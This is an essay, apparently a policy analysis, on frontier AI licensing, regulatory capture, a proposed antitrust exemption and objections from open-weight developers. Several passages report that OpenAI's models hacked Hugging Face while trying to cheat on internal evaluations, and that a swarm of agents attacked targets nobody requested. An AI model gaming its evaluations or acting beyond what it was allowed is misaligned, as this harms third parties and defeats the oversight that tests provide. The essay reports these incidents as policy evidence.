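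When Anthropic released its framework in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance, and they did. In a later exchange on X, Amodei said that concentrating power through regulation or spreading it widely without regulation was a "false choice". He said Silicon Valley treats regulation, capture and concentrated power as the same thing, while many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

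That September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson responded with an unusually detailed version of the capture charge in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). One of his points is that the essay asks Congress for transparency and outside audits but does not mention product liability. An audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company, while liability grows with what a product does and so would fall mainly on companies with many users, including Anthropic.

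This is the kind of evidence Yandle recommends looking for, but it is ambiguous because liability may also be a barrier to entry. A lawsuit that Anthropic could settle might bankrupt a start-up, and an open-weight developer could face claims over copies that strangers have modified. It still counts against Anthropic if the company supports the duties it can easily afford and stays silent about liability, which it might find expensive.

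Erickson also warned that if Congress tied approval to model size, Anthropic would win approval and start-ups would not. That may be true of a threshold based on size alone, but the June framework also has revenue and research-spending limits, which would spare most start-ups. His argument is stronger for Meta, which he considers the competitor with the most to lose. He puts its open models about four months behind the best closed ones and expects the gap to close unless Washington preserves it. Meta can afford any number of audits, but it might have much more trouble with a condition that no developer who publishes weights can meet.

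*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares AI firms that ask for licensing to makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no generic ever reaches the market. A free model that is nearly as good as a paid one does hold prices down, much as a generic does. But regulators can approve a generic cheaply because it contains the same active ingredient as a drug they have already tested. An open-weight model is a different product from its closed competitor, and users can remove its safeguards, so a regulator might have a legitimate reason to test it more strictly.

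Timothy Carney thinks "capture" is the wrong word. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), he writes that big business doesn't need to capture the regulations because, as their father, it already has "custody" of them. In 2023, Hawley worried about capture in the usual sense, where an industry captures the agency that regulates it. Carney's concern is closer to Marcus's, about rules that favour large companies from the start. Stigler's phrase covers both, since he said that industries benefit from how regulation is designed as well as from how officials operate it.

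The distinction affects the remedy. Limits on officials taking industry jobs may keep industry from capturing an agency, but they won't help if the statute itself shuts out competitors. A legislature would have to deal with that before passing the law, by finding out who drafted each clause and whom it would exclude. Carney's version also fits the current situation better, because the United States has no AI licensing agency to capture, while companies are already handing draft laws to legislators.

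Some people who support regulation also distrust the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the liberal *New Republic*, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

By September 2026 the debate had shifted to a request that looked worse for the companies than licensing did. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. If two AI companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court might well view that as competitors restricting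 output.

Fear of regulatory scrutiny may already affect safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. The legal publication Lawfare suggests this may have been because sharing unreleased models would have attracted regulators. Felstead (2025) argues that cooperation between the leading labs could reduce catastrophic risks by easing the pressure to cut corners, though he also sees dangers in agreements that limit output, divide markets or share sensitive information.

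In July 2026 Senator Schiff and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to remove the legal risk. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about listed dangers, including help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and theft or copying of models by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI if their "exclusive purpose" was to reduce these dangers. They would have to notify the Justice Department before starting a delay but would not need its permission.

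Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), whose authors belong to an institute that advised the bill's sponsors, defends the bill at length. It describes a collective-action problem in which a company that takes extra time to test a model loses ground to those that don't. If the leading companies could agree to wait, each could be careful without falling behind the others.

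Their main example is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one. US companies say that Chinese developers have distilled their closed models on an industrial scale. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation, because of antitrust concerns. In-house lawyers have little official guidance to reassure them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and official advice on a particular plan can take months.

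The paper compares the bill to a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. The comparison works for half of the bill, because the 2015 law covers companies sharing information and helping one another, but an agreement to delay products is a much bigger step.

The bill's protections are also weakest for delays. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes the bill as preserving existing safeguards against price-fixing and monopolisation, but the clause that rules out price-fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to information-sharing. There may be an innocent reason for this. A delay is itself a limit on output, so applying the full list of prohibitions to delays might have cancelled the permission to agree on them. Still, the text does not limit an agreed delay to the participants' own models.

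Read literally, the bill could protect cloud companies and AI labs that agreed to deny computing power to an open-weight developer they considered dangerous. They would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety, which might be difficult. If they did, the Justice Department could not stop them just by showing harm to competition. It would have to show that the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The government would also have to keep their notice secret, so the developer might not find out why it was refused computing power.

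In his September essay, Amodei asked for something narrower, either a waiver "for certain kinds of safety conversations" or government mediation between the companies. The reaction was hostile. Sacks, who had left the White House, told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that lobby for new regulations and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic directly.

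*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller model developer, thought the calls for safety looked like an anti-competitive scheme in disguise. The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' bid for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Before the argument became public, however, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

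Theory supports Ferguson's point about the combination. Cartels tend to break down because a member cheats or an outsider takes their customers. Evaluators working in each company's offices would deter cheating on agreed delays, while a licence that outsiders struggled to obtain would limit new competition. Companies that wanted a cartel would therefore have good reason to ask for both measures.

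Companies with honest motives would also make both requests, because a joint slowdown makes nobody safer if a member secretly carries on or an outsider overtakes the group and releases the dangerous model first. Nobody can therefore judge a company's motives from the two requests alone. The details of the agreement might help, such as who may join, how long a delay can last and whether officials can end it because of the damage to competition.

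Most specialists seem to think that a broad antitrust exemption is unnecessary. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts with varied politics in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common answer was that existing law could cope but guidance from the agencies would help. One panellist recalled a long history of industries setting anti-competitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also finds that current law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

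The 1978 case shows why judges distrust safety as an excuse for limiting competition, but it also suggests that AI companies are right to worry about agreeing to a delay, even a sincere one. Just Security adds that agency guidance would not protect them from private lawsuits or state law. Guidance is probably enough for most information sharing. The companies have a better case for legislation on delays, but an exemption for delays could also harm competitors most.

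### What it would take to prove capture

A company's motive for warning about its models is not evidence of whether they are dangerous, just as fires are a real danger even though smoke alarm sellers profit from the fear of them. Motive matters more when the company asks the public to take its word, for example about tests that no outsider has seen, and the remedy in that case is to get evidence from someone else.

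In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard for proving capture than most accusers do. They argue that anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest requires, in enough detail for others to dispute it. The accuser should then show that the industry deliberately tried to move regulation away from the public interest, and that its efforts plausibly caused the shift.

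The benchmark is the hardest part to agree on in AI. Someone who thinks frontier models are fairly harmless will regard any licence as excessive, and may take that as a sign of capture. Someone who fears a catastrophe may find the same licence too weak. They could still agree on more modest tests, such as whether a rule treats equally dangerous models alike, or whether it avoids requirements that cost money without reducing risk. A rule that failed those tests would look bad regardless of how dangerous one thought the models were.

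Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation at all, and weak if the industry has bent the rules in its favour but the rules still do more good than harm. A self-serving clause is a reason to repeal the whole law only if the capture is strong, though critics who find such a clause often conclude that the law should go.

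A regulator can favour older and larger companies without having been captured, so a record of favouring them does not prove capture. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter modelled a drug regulator that learns about each product over time and decides when it knows enough to approve it. Approving a bad drug damages the regulator's reputation, while waiting brings complaints from patients. The first drug for a disease tends to be approved quickly because patients have nothing else, whereas a later, similar drug has less public pressure behind it. Large firms that have submitted many drugs may also do better because the regulator knows their work and has less left to learn.

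An AI regulator could easily behave the same way. Its staff would get to know Anthropic's and OpenAI's test reports, and they might want more evidence before approving open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. If the regulator approved the large companies' models in a month and a newcomer's in four, the newcomer would suffer as much as it would under capture, but the cause would be caution and familiarity. To tell the difference, researchers could compare applications that gave the regulator equally good evidence about similar risks. Capture would be the more likely explanation if, among these, the delays were longest for products that competed directly with those of companies close to the agency.

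Proving that AI companies sought licensing to protect themselves from competition would require specific evidence. An internal message showing that a company favoured a clause because it would hurt competitors would be strong evidence of intent. So would a company's insistence on an expensive requirement after its own experts had concluded that it did nothing for safety. Successive drafts of a law could then show whether legislators had chosen the company's wording over a version that served the same purpose at less cost to rivals. The effect on competition cannot be measured yet because no federal licensing law is in force.

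The public record so far doesn't meet this standard. Anthropic's June framework would impose costs on Anthropic and exempt the start-ups it supposedly fears, which is close to the version of the invented example in which the incumbent loses money. A follower of Peltzman could answer that the exemption was needed to get a law passed. But if the theory predicts capture with or without an exemption, the exemption isn't evidence for either side. The more serious suspicion concerns large open-weight developers, which the framework does cover. Whether stricter conditions for them would be protectionist depends on how much danger open release adds, and evidence about Anthropic's motives can't answer that.

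An easier way to test companies' intent would be to amend the Banks–Schiff bill so that companies may agree to delay only their own models. A company that only wanted to slow down alongside willing competitors would lose very little from this change, so lobbying against it would be some evidence of another motive.

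## What open-source and smaller developers object to

Open-source developers can make most of their case without mentioning anyone's motives, because a rule can shut them out even if nobody meant it to. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that the few people whose safety proposals would rule out open weights describe this as collateral damage. Even if every executive who has called for licensing did so out of honest fear, a developer who had published a model's weights still couldn't withdraw them on an official's order, and a volunteer project might still have nobody to sign the application.

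### No control after release

Technology companies defended open models in a July 2026 open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but even that letter accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The disagreement is about which duties still make sense for developers after they lose that control.

Some duties conflict with the terms of open-source licenses. In June 2026 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking California to amend its AI Transparency Act. A proposed clause would make developers revoke the license of any user who failed to meet certain obligations. Standard open-source licenses are permanent and irrevocable, so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing it. The coalition suggested that developers tell users about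 good practice in the documentation instead. The law already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system, so the state would have lost little by agreeing.

Duties to watch for misuse or to withdraw a dangerous model are harder to redraft, because they have an obvious safety purpose. A legislature could waive them for open models or require more testing before release to compensate. People who fear open models will see developers' loss of control after release as a reason to require permission first, and the objection doesn't refute them. Still, an open developer could comply with a licence only if its conditions end at publication.

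### Answering for what strangers build

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, responded to Anderljung and colleagues' licensing proposal within days of its publication. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a tool useful for everything will never be used to do harm. The law usually punishes the person who misuses such a tool, not its maker, so he wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI, for example in medicine, rather than the training of models.

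Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That argument has been difficult to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the company's internal evaluations (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). One could call testing a kind of use, but a law that covered only finished products would not have applied to these tests.

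Hugging Face knew whom to approach for compensation. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the Cornell computer scientist Yoav Artzi (2026) mentions the incident as an example of why it helps to have a liable party, and says that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a $100 million settlement. If a stranger had done the same damage with a modified open model, the victim might never have identified the culprit, and the obvious company to sue would then have been the one that published the original weights.

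Several states, including California and New York, have tried to enact or extend this kind of liability, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). A developer can fairly be held liable for what it could have found out before release, such as how easily users can remove the safeguards and what the model can do without them, but it cannot examine in advance a product that somebody else builds two years later.

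### Projects with nobody to license

In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to put duties on every developer of a "foundation model", a general-purpose model that others adapt. Six organisations that support open AI, including GitHub, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, responded with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Many of their objections concern how open projects are organised. EleutherAI, for example, spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity while releasing large language models.

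The Parliament's text would have required someone to keep a model's documentation for ten years, but it is unclear who would do this in a loose collaboration. Developers would also have needed a quality management system. This usually requires specialised staff and a final product whose purpose sets the standard, and volunteers who train a model for research may have neither. Developers would also have had to record energy use, which only the owner of the computers can measure. BigScience, which built the multilingual model BLOOM, brought together more than 1,200 researchers and trained the model on a French public supercomputer it did not own.

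The strength of the objection also depends on the size of these projects. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and trained on about 366 billion tokens, so by the rule of thumb given earlier it took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twenty-fifth of the compute threshold in Anthropic's framework. That framework also exempts any developer without large revenue or research spending. The objection is therefore strong against the Parliament's text and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023, which had no size threshold, but weak against most later proposals. As computing gets cheaper, though, a volunteer project could eventually cross a fixed threshold.

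The final EU law, adopted in 2024, partly matched the six organisations' position. It exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Delay and legal uncertainty

A government can discourage open release without banning it. AI Frontiers argues that developers of open models above a compute or cost threshold face liability of unknown size with "no clear path to compliance", because legislators, agencies and courts disagree about what counts as acceptable risk or reasonable care. Closed developers face the same uncertainty, but they can change their product when the rules become clearer.

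Companies that sell access to their models have more reason to accept legal risk than developers who give the weights away. Suppose lawyers estimate a 1% chance of a $200 million claim over a new model. The expected cost is $2 million. A company that expects to earn $1 billion by selling access will launch anyway. A developer that gives the weights away must find some other benefit worth more than $2 million, and a university probably can't.

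There is little evidence that regulation has already had this effect. AI Frontiers notes that Meta delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested it might keep its best future models closed, citing new safety concerns. OpenAI released an open model in August 2025 but kept the stronger GPT-5, released two days later, closed. No licensing law forced either company's decision, and both had commercial reasons for it.

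Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicted in July 2026 that the US government would ban, or delay indefinitely, any open model well above the level of GPT-5.5 (Lambert, 2026, *6 months to live for open models*). He also thought that any review would be slower for open models, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their developers are better at lobbying.

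Licensing delays would affect many people who never train a model. Lambert points out that businesses choose open models on the assumption that better ones will follow. If review delays the next model, they may have to switch to a closed service, even though the model they already have still works.

### Standards that assume a hosted model

When a law requires "reasonable care", courts often look at what other companies in the industry do. The leading AI companies filter prompts, monitor accounts and cut off abusers. If these become the customary precautions, a developer that publishes weights may look careless for omitting steps it cannot take. AI Frontiers makes this complaint about the field's emerging standards, which it says come mainly from closed developers.

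The six organisations said much the same about the European Parliament's text in 2023. They thought its drafters had in mind a finished chatbot with millions of users, whereas models like BLOOM are research materials that people are supposed to adapt before use. They also saw less need to make developers hire independent auditors when any expert could already download the model and examine it.

Howard argued that if regulators require a general-purpose model to be safe in everyone's hands, developers can comply only by keeping the model private and offering the public a restricted service. People inside a few companies would then have much more capable tools than everyone else, and could use them to build the next generation faster. He thought a licensing board with the final say over this technology might become the most powerful body in the world.

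The strict standards may still be right. AI Frontiers concedes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's access controls measurably reduce several kinds of risk, but argues that others share the job of preventing harm, including businesses that deploy models, banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers who control the ingredients of weapons. A standard that accounted for these other safeguards would be fairer to open developers, but a regulator would need evidence that they worked before relying on them.

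### California's Senate Bill 1047

Nearly all these objections came up in the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill did not create a licence, since no official had to approve a model.

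Open developers objected most to the shutdown duty. The first version covered copies of a model and models derived from it, and many took this to include copies that strangers had downloaded. If so, nobody could legally have published a covered model. Wiener answered this objection by amending the bill so that the duty applied only to models the developer controlled. In August, after the change, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in *Fortune* that the "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on models that might disappear. By then the duty no longer covered copies that programmers already had, although a developer might still have had to shut down a version that it hosted for them.

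The treatment of modified models was harder to fix. At first, the original developer was responsible for almost anything others made from its model. After several amendments, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its new developer, but only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest well-known open model of the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible unless someone fine-tuned its model with nearly that much compute.

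Almost all fine-tuning costs far less, especially the kind that removes safeguards. The original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent critical harm from these cheap modifications, which are also the most likely source of misuse.

This objection is easy to overstate, though. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, whereas earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. It also no longer required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Developers could have published a model if they had tested it with its safeguards removed and found that it added little to what criminals could already do. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train, so Llama 3.1 fell well below the threshold, and no volunteer project came close to it.

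The remaining dispute concerned future models from companies like Meta, and everyone who hoped to build on them. Such a company would have had to decide what reasonable care meant for a model it could not change after release, with no court decisions to guide it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly for other reasons. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

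### The dispute of July 2026

The next major dispute was over Chinese models. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models.

Within days there were reports that Washington might restrict such models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four ideas that officials had considered the year before:

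- adding Chinese AI labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a government licence
- an official security warning against using their models
- an order making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Officials who opposed heavy regulation had stopped all four, but some of them had since left. One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, publicly accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

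The administration then tried to distinguish openness from theft. It supported open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Meanwhile, Beijing was considering its own export limits on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

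Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter on 24 July. They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot.

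OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories of the open letter supporting open-weight AI, as Constantin reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). By the next day, OpenAI was on the list of 32 signatories in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google had joined by 26 July, when the Chinese technology site IT之家 counted 50 signatories in *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's updated copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 names, including EleutherAI and Lambert's Interconnects. Anthropic never signed, though Amodei said that he also opposed a ban.

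Signing the letter committed a company to very little. It does not discuss licensing or mandatory testing before release, so OpenAI could sign it without giving up its June proposal for compulsory federal evaluations. The long list of signatories shows wide opposition to banning open weights, but it does not show how many of them would oppose a frontier licence.

In early August the White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The question of Chinese models remained unresolved, and officials could still use the Entity List.

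### Different interests in the same camp

Artzi thinks self-interest has taken over this debate on all sides, and he includes himself. He discloses that he works for Google DeepMind. Open models are also vital to academic research, including his own, because researchers need to look inside a model and change it. Hobbyists want much the same freedom, usually with no prospect of making money from it.

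Some start-ups train open models, and others build on them. Lambert reports that a representative of Reflection AI, which trains open models, asked for capability-based exemptions for such models at a June meeting about the federal review, although the company had not yet released a public model. Replit sells a programming service that runs on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would force companies like Replit to buy access from the same incumbents that were asking for the rules.

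Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains when many organisations run their own models, particularly if none is big enough to design its own chips, as Artzi observes. In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. 吕 also explains that Microsoft signed the letter despite its large stake in OpenAI because open models protect it from depending on a single supplier. Venture investors need cheap models because few of the start-ups they fund could afford to train one. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* makes the public version of this case, that free code lowers research costs and makes it easier to start a company.

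Meta used to be the camp's strongest member, but its interest may be changing. Llama was worth its cost to Meta because free models hurt competitors who charge for theirs. If Meta keeps its best models closed, it will have less reason to fight for open release of frontier models. The underlying problem, according to Artzi, is that volunteers can donate labour to a software project, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model.

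An exemption for small developers would satisfy a university that trains its own modest models. It would do much less for a start-up that builds on a large company's open model, because the rule would still cover the large company. Most of the developers who object use weights that someone else paid to train, so a licensing rule can hurt them even if they are exempt.

### What some of them would accept

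Most of these critics accept some rules. The six organisations of 2023 accepted basic duties on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market, but wanted heavier duties to apply only to commercial models or those above a threshold. Howard would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks before some connections. The Open Source Initiative prefers labelling and evaluating open models to excluding them.

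Lambert is more reluctant. He admits that open models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos raise a hard question, but thinks only an international agreement could limit them, because anyone could still get a model from elsewhere if the United States banned it. In their June 2026 essay *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Kevin Xu also say that the security implications of frontier open models are worth monitoring. They warn that restrictions aimed at China would push other countries towards Chinese models.

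AI Frontiers concedes the most to supporters of licensing. It says governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with public testers such as CAISI, and record their reasons for releasing the model. It says there are few good objections to this, and notes that the big companies have resisted similar reporting duties. Open developers could comply, because all the work would come before publication.

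This is close to OpenAI's blueprint, but the MONITOR Act would add a government decision at the end. AI Frontiers would also allow restrictions, but only on strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. The government would have to prove that a model was too dangerous to publish, whereas under a licence the developer would have to satisfy the government that it was safe enough.

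## The case for licensing despite the companies' interest in it

A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, and supporters think it belongs there because some mistakes cannot be reversed. A company can patch a faulty program, but it cannot recall a virus that somebody made with a model's help, or the model itself once the weights are published.

Supporters also doubt that developers can judge their own models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave technical reasons for this doubt. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed before release, and it is hard to make safeguards reliable on a widely used model. They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. The models of 2023 did not yet seem severely dangerous to them, but they wanted rules for any model that *could* be, because no one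 can know whether a model is dangerous before testing it. Licensing on these terms would delay many harmless models.

Competition makes it even harder for developers to judge themselves, because one that spends three more months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group that builds no models, thinks this worry is real. According to its July 2026 paper, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers, including Anthropic, had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years.

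Disclosure does not solve this problem. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but ARI objects that no law requires the safety practices to be adequate. A developer could publish a lax plan, follow it, report an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Victims could sue afterwards, but a pandemic would cost far more than the company could pay.

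### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

Amodei, who has a great deal to gain from licensing, made the best-known case for it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published alongside Anthropic's framework in June 2026. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He bases his proposal mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration. He argues that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

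Amodei did not always want rules this strict. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that models might one day help to make biological weapons or act against their makers' wishes, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He feared that a law written then would demand a lot of useless work and miss the real risks. He had learned this from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he says, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. So the company backed transparency laws in the three states, expecting the disclosures to show what stricter rules should target.

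He says the evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He thinks its ability to find security flaws showed that frontier models threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He is less definite about other dangers, saying that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from models acting on their own "may not be far behind".

By his own reasoning, the case for binding rules is strongest for cyberattacks, but his proposal would also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, where the 95% problem could easily return. That matters for the capture dispute because a test that protects nobody costs a small company proportionately more than a large one.

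The comparison with drugs raises another problem for Amodei. Later in the same essay he complains that American and European regulators take seven or eight years over a typical candidate drug, partly because they assume that most candidates will fail, and he wants them to move much faster. He acknowledges the contrast, saying he worries more about slow approval for the products of AI and more about missed risks for AI itself. But an AI regulator could develop the same habits. He would confine it to four kinds of risk and protect developers against political favouritism, but neither measure limits how long officials may take. OpenAI's blueprint deals with delay more directly, by letting a developer go ahead if the testers miss their deadline.

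### Why he now wants to slow down

By September, Amodei thought that tests before release came too late in the process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and in the attack on Hugging Face that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

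That figure is a forecast by an interested party. The incident is better evidence, since it involved a competitor's models and OpenAI confirmed it. Amodei adds that less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He saw little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous agents from models that could barely act. He argues that today's models are a "gold mine" for such research and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore wants companies to coordinate, so that each has time to do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He is frank about why one company will not slow down alone, but members of a cartel offer one another the same assurance, so the hostile reaction to his request for an antitrust waiver was predictable.

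Anthropic committed on its own to the first part of the plan, which gives outside evaluators employee-level access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, reports that these evaluators have started work. It also proposes five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on using new models to improve their successors.

The most far-reaching proposal, which got less attention, would let an agency stop a company from training a model at all if the model's abilities had exceeded what its safeguards could handle, even without an imminent danger. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls this "something close to a license to train". It goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic had shown lawmakers in October, which would let the government act only against imminent risks. Anthropic has not said which of the two it prefers.

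### Supporters with no model to sell

AI companies' interest in these powers is easier to discount because ARI, which sells no models, wants the government to have them too. ARI's plan would also leave the companies less room to write the rules than they have proposed for themselves. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the government would set minimum safety standards. Each covered developer would publish a framework that met them, including the conditions under which it would stop development or deployment, and federal examiners would check both the framework and the company's conduct. Companies could contribute their expertise, but officials would make the final decision.

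ARI does not ask for a licence in the strict sense, since a developer that met the standards would not need separate permission for each model. It does want named senior officials to have an emergency power to halt a model's development, internal use or release immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which an industry seeking lasting protection from competitors would be unlikely to request.

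ARI also makes an argument that should appeal to people who distrust regulators. Like Ball and Conner, ARI thinks the federal government already licenses models in practice, noting that officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June. ARI argues that a statute would at least make the government defend its decisions in court. This is persuasive for hosted models but less so for small open-weight developers, whom officials have mostly left alone so far.

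ARI has had some contact with Anthropic. Amodei thanked ARI's president, Brad Carson, for comments on a draft of the June essay. But other people outside the companies want more than Anthropic does. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, calls even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that an unregulated race for customers and investment is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he believes that Amodei means what he says. But he doesn't want Amodei to design the rules. He thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He would start with more aggressive FTC enforcement and with liability for the harm that AI products cause.

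### How well the replies answer the charge

Companies most often reply that small developers are exempt. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED answered that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, now that a competitive frontier model takes billions of dollars to build. The exemption refutes the claim that Anthropic's proposal would crush garage projects and university labs, but it doesn't help the few newcomers with enough money to threaten Anthropic, who are the ones an incumbent would most want to keep out.

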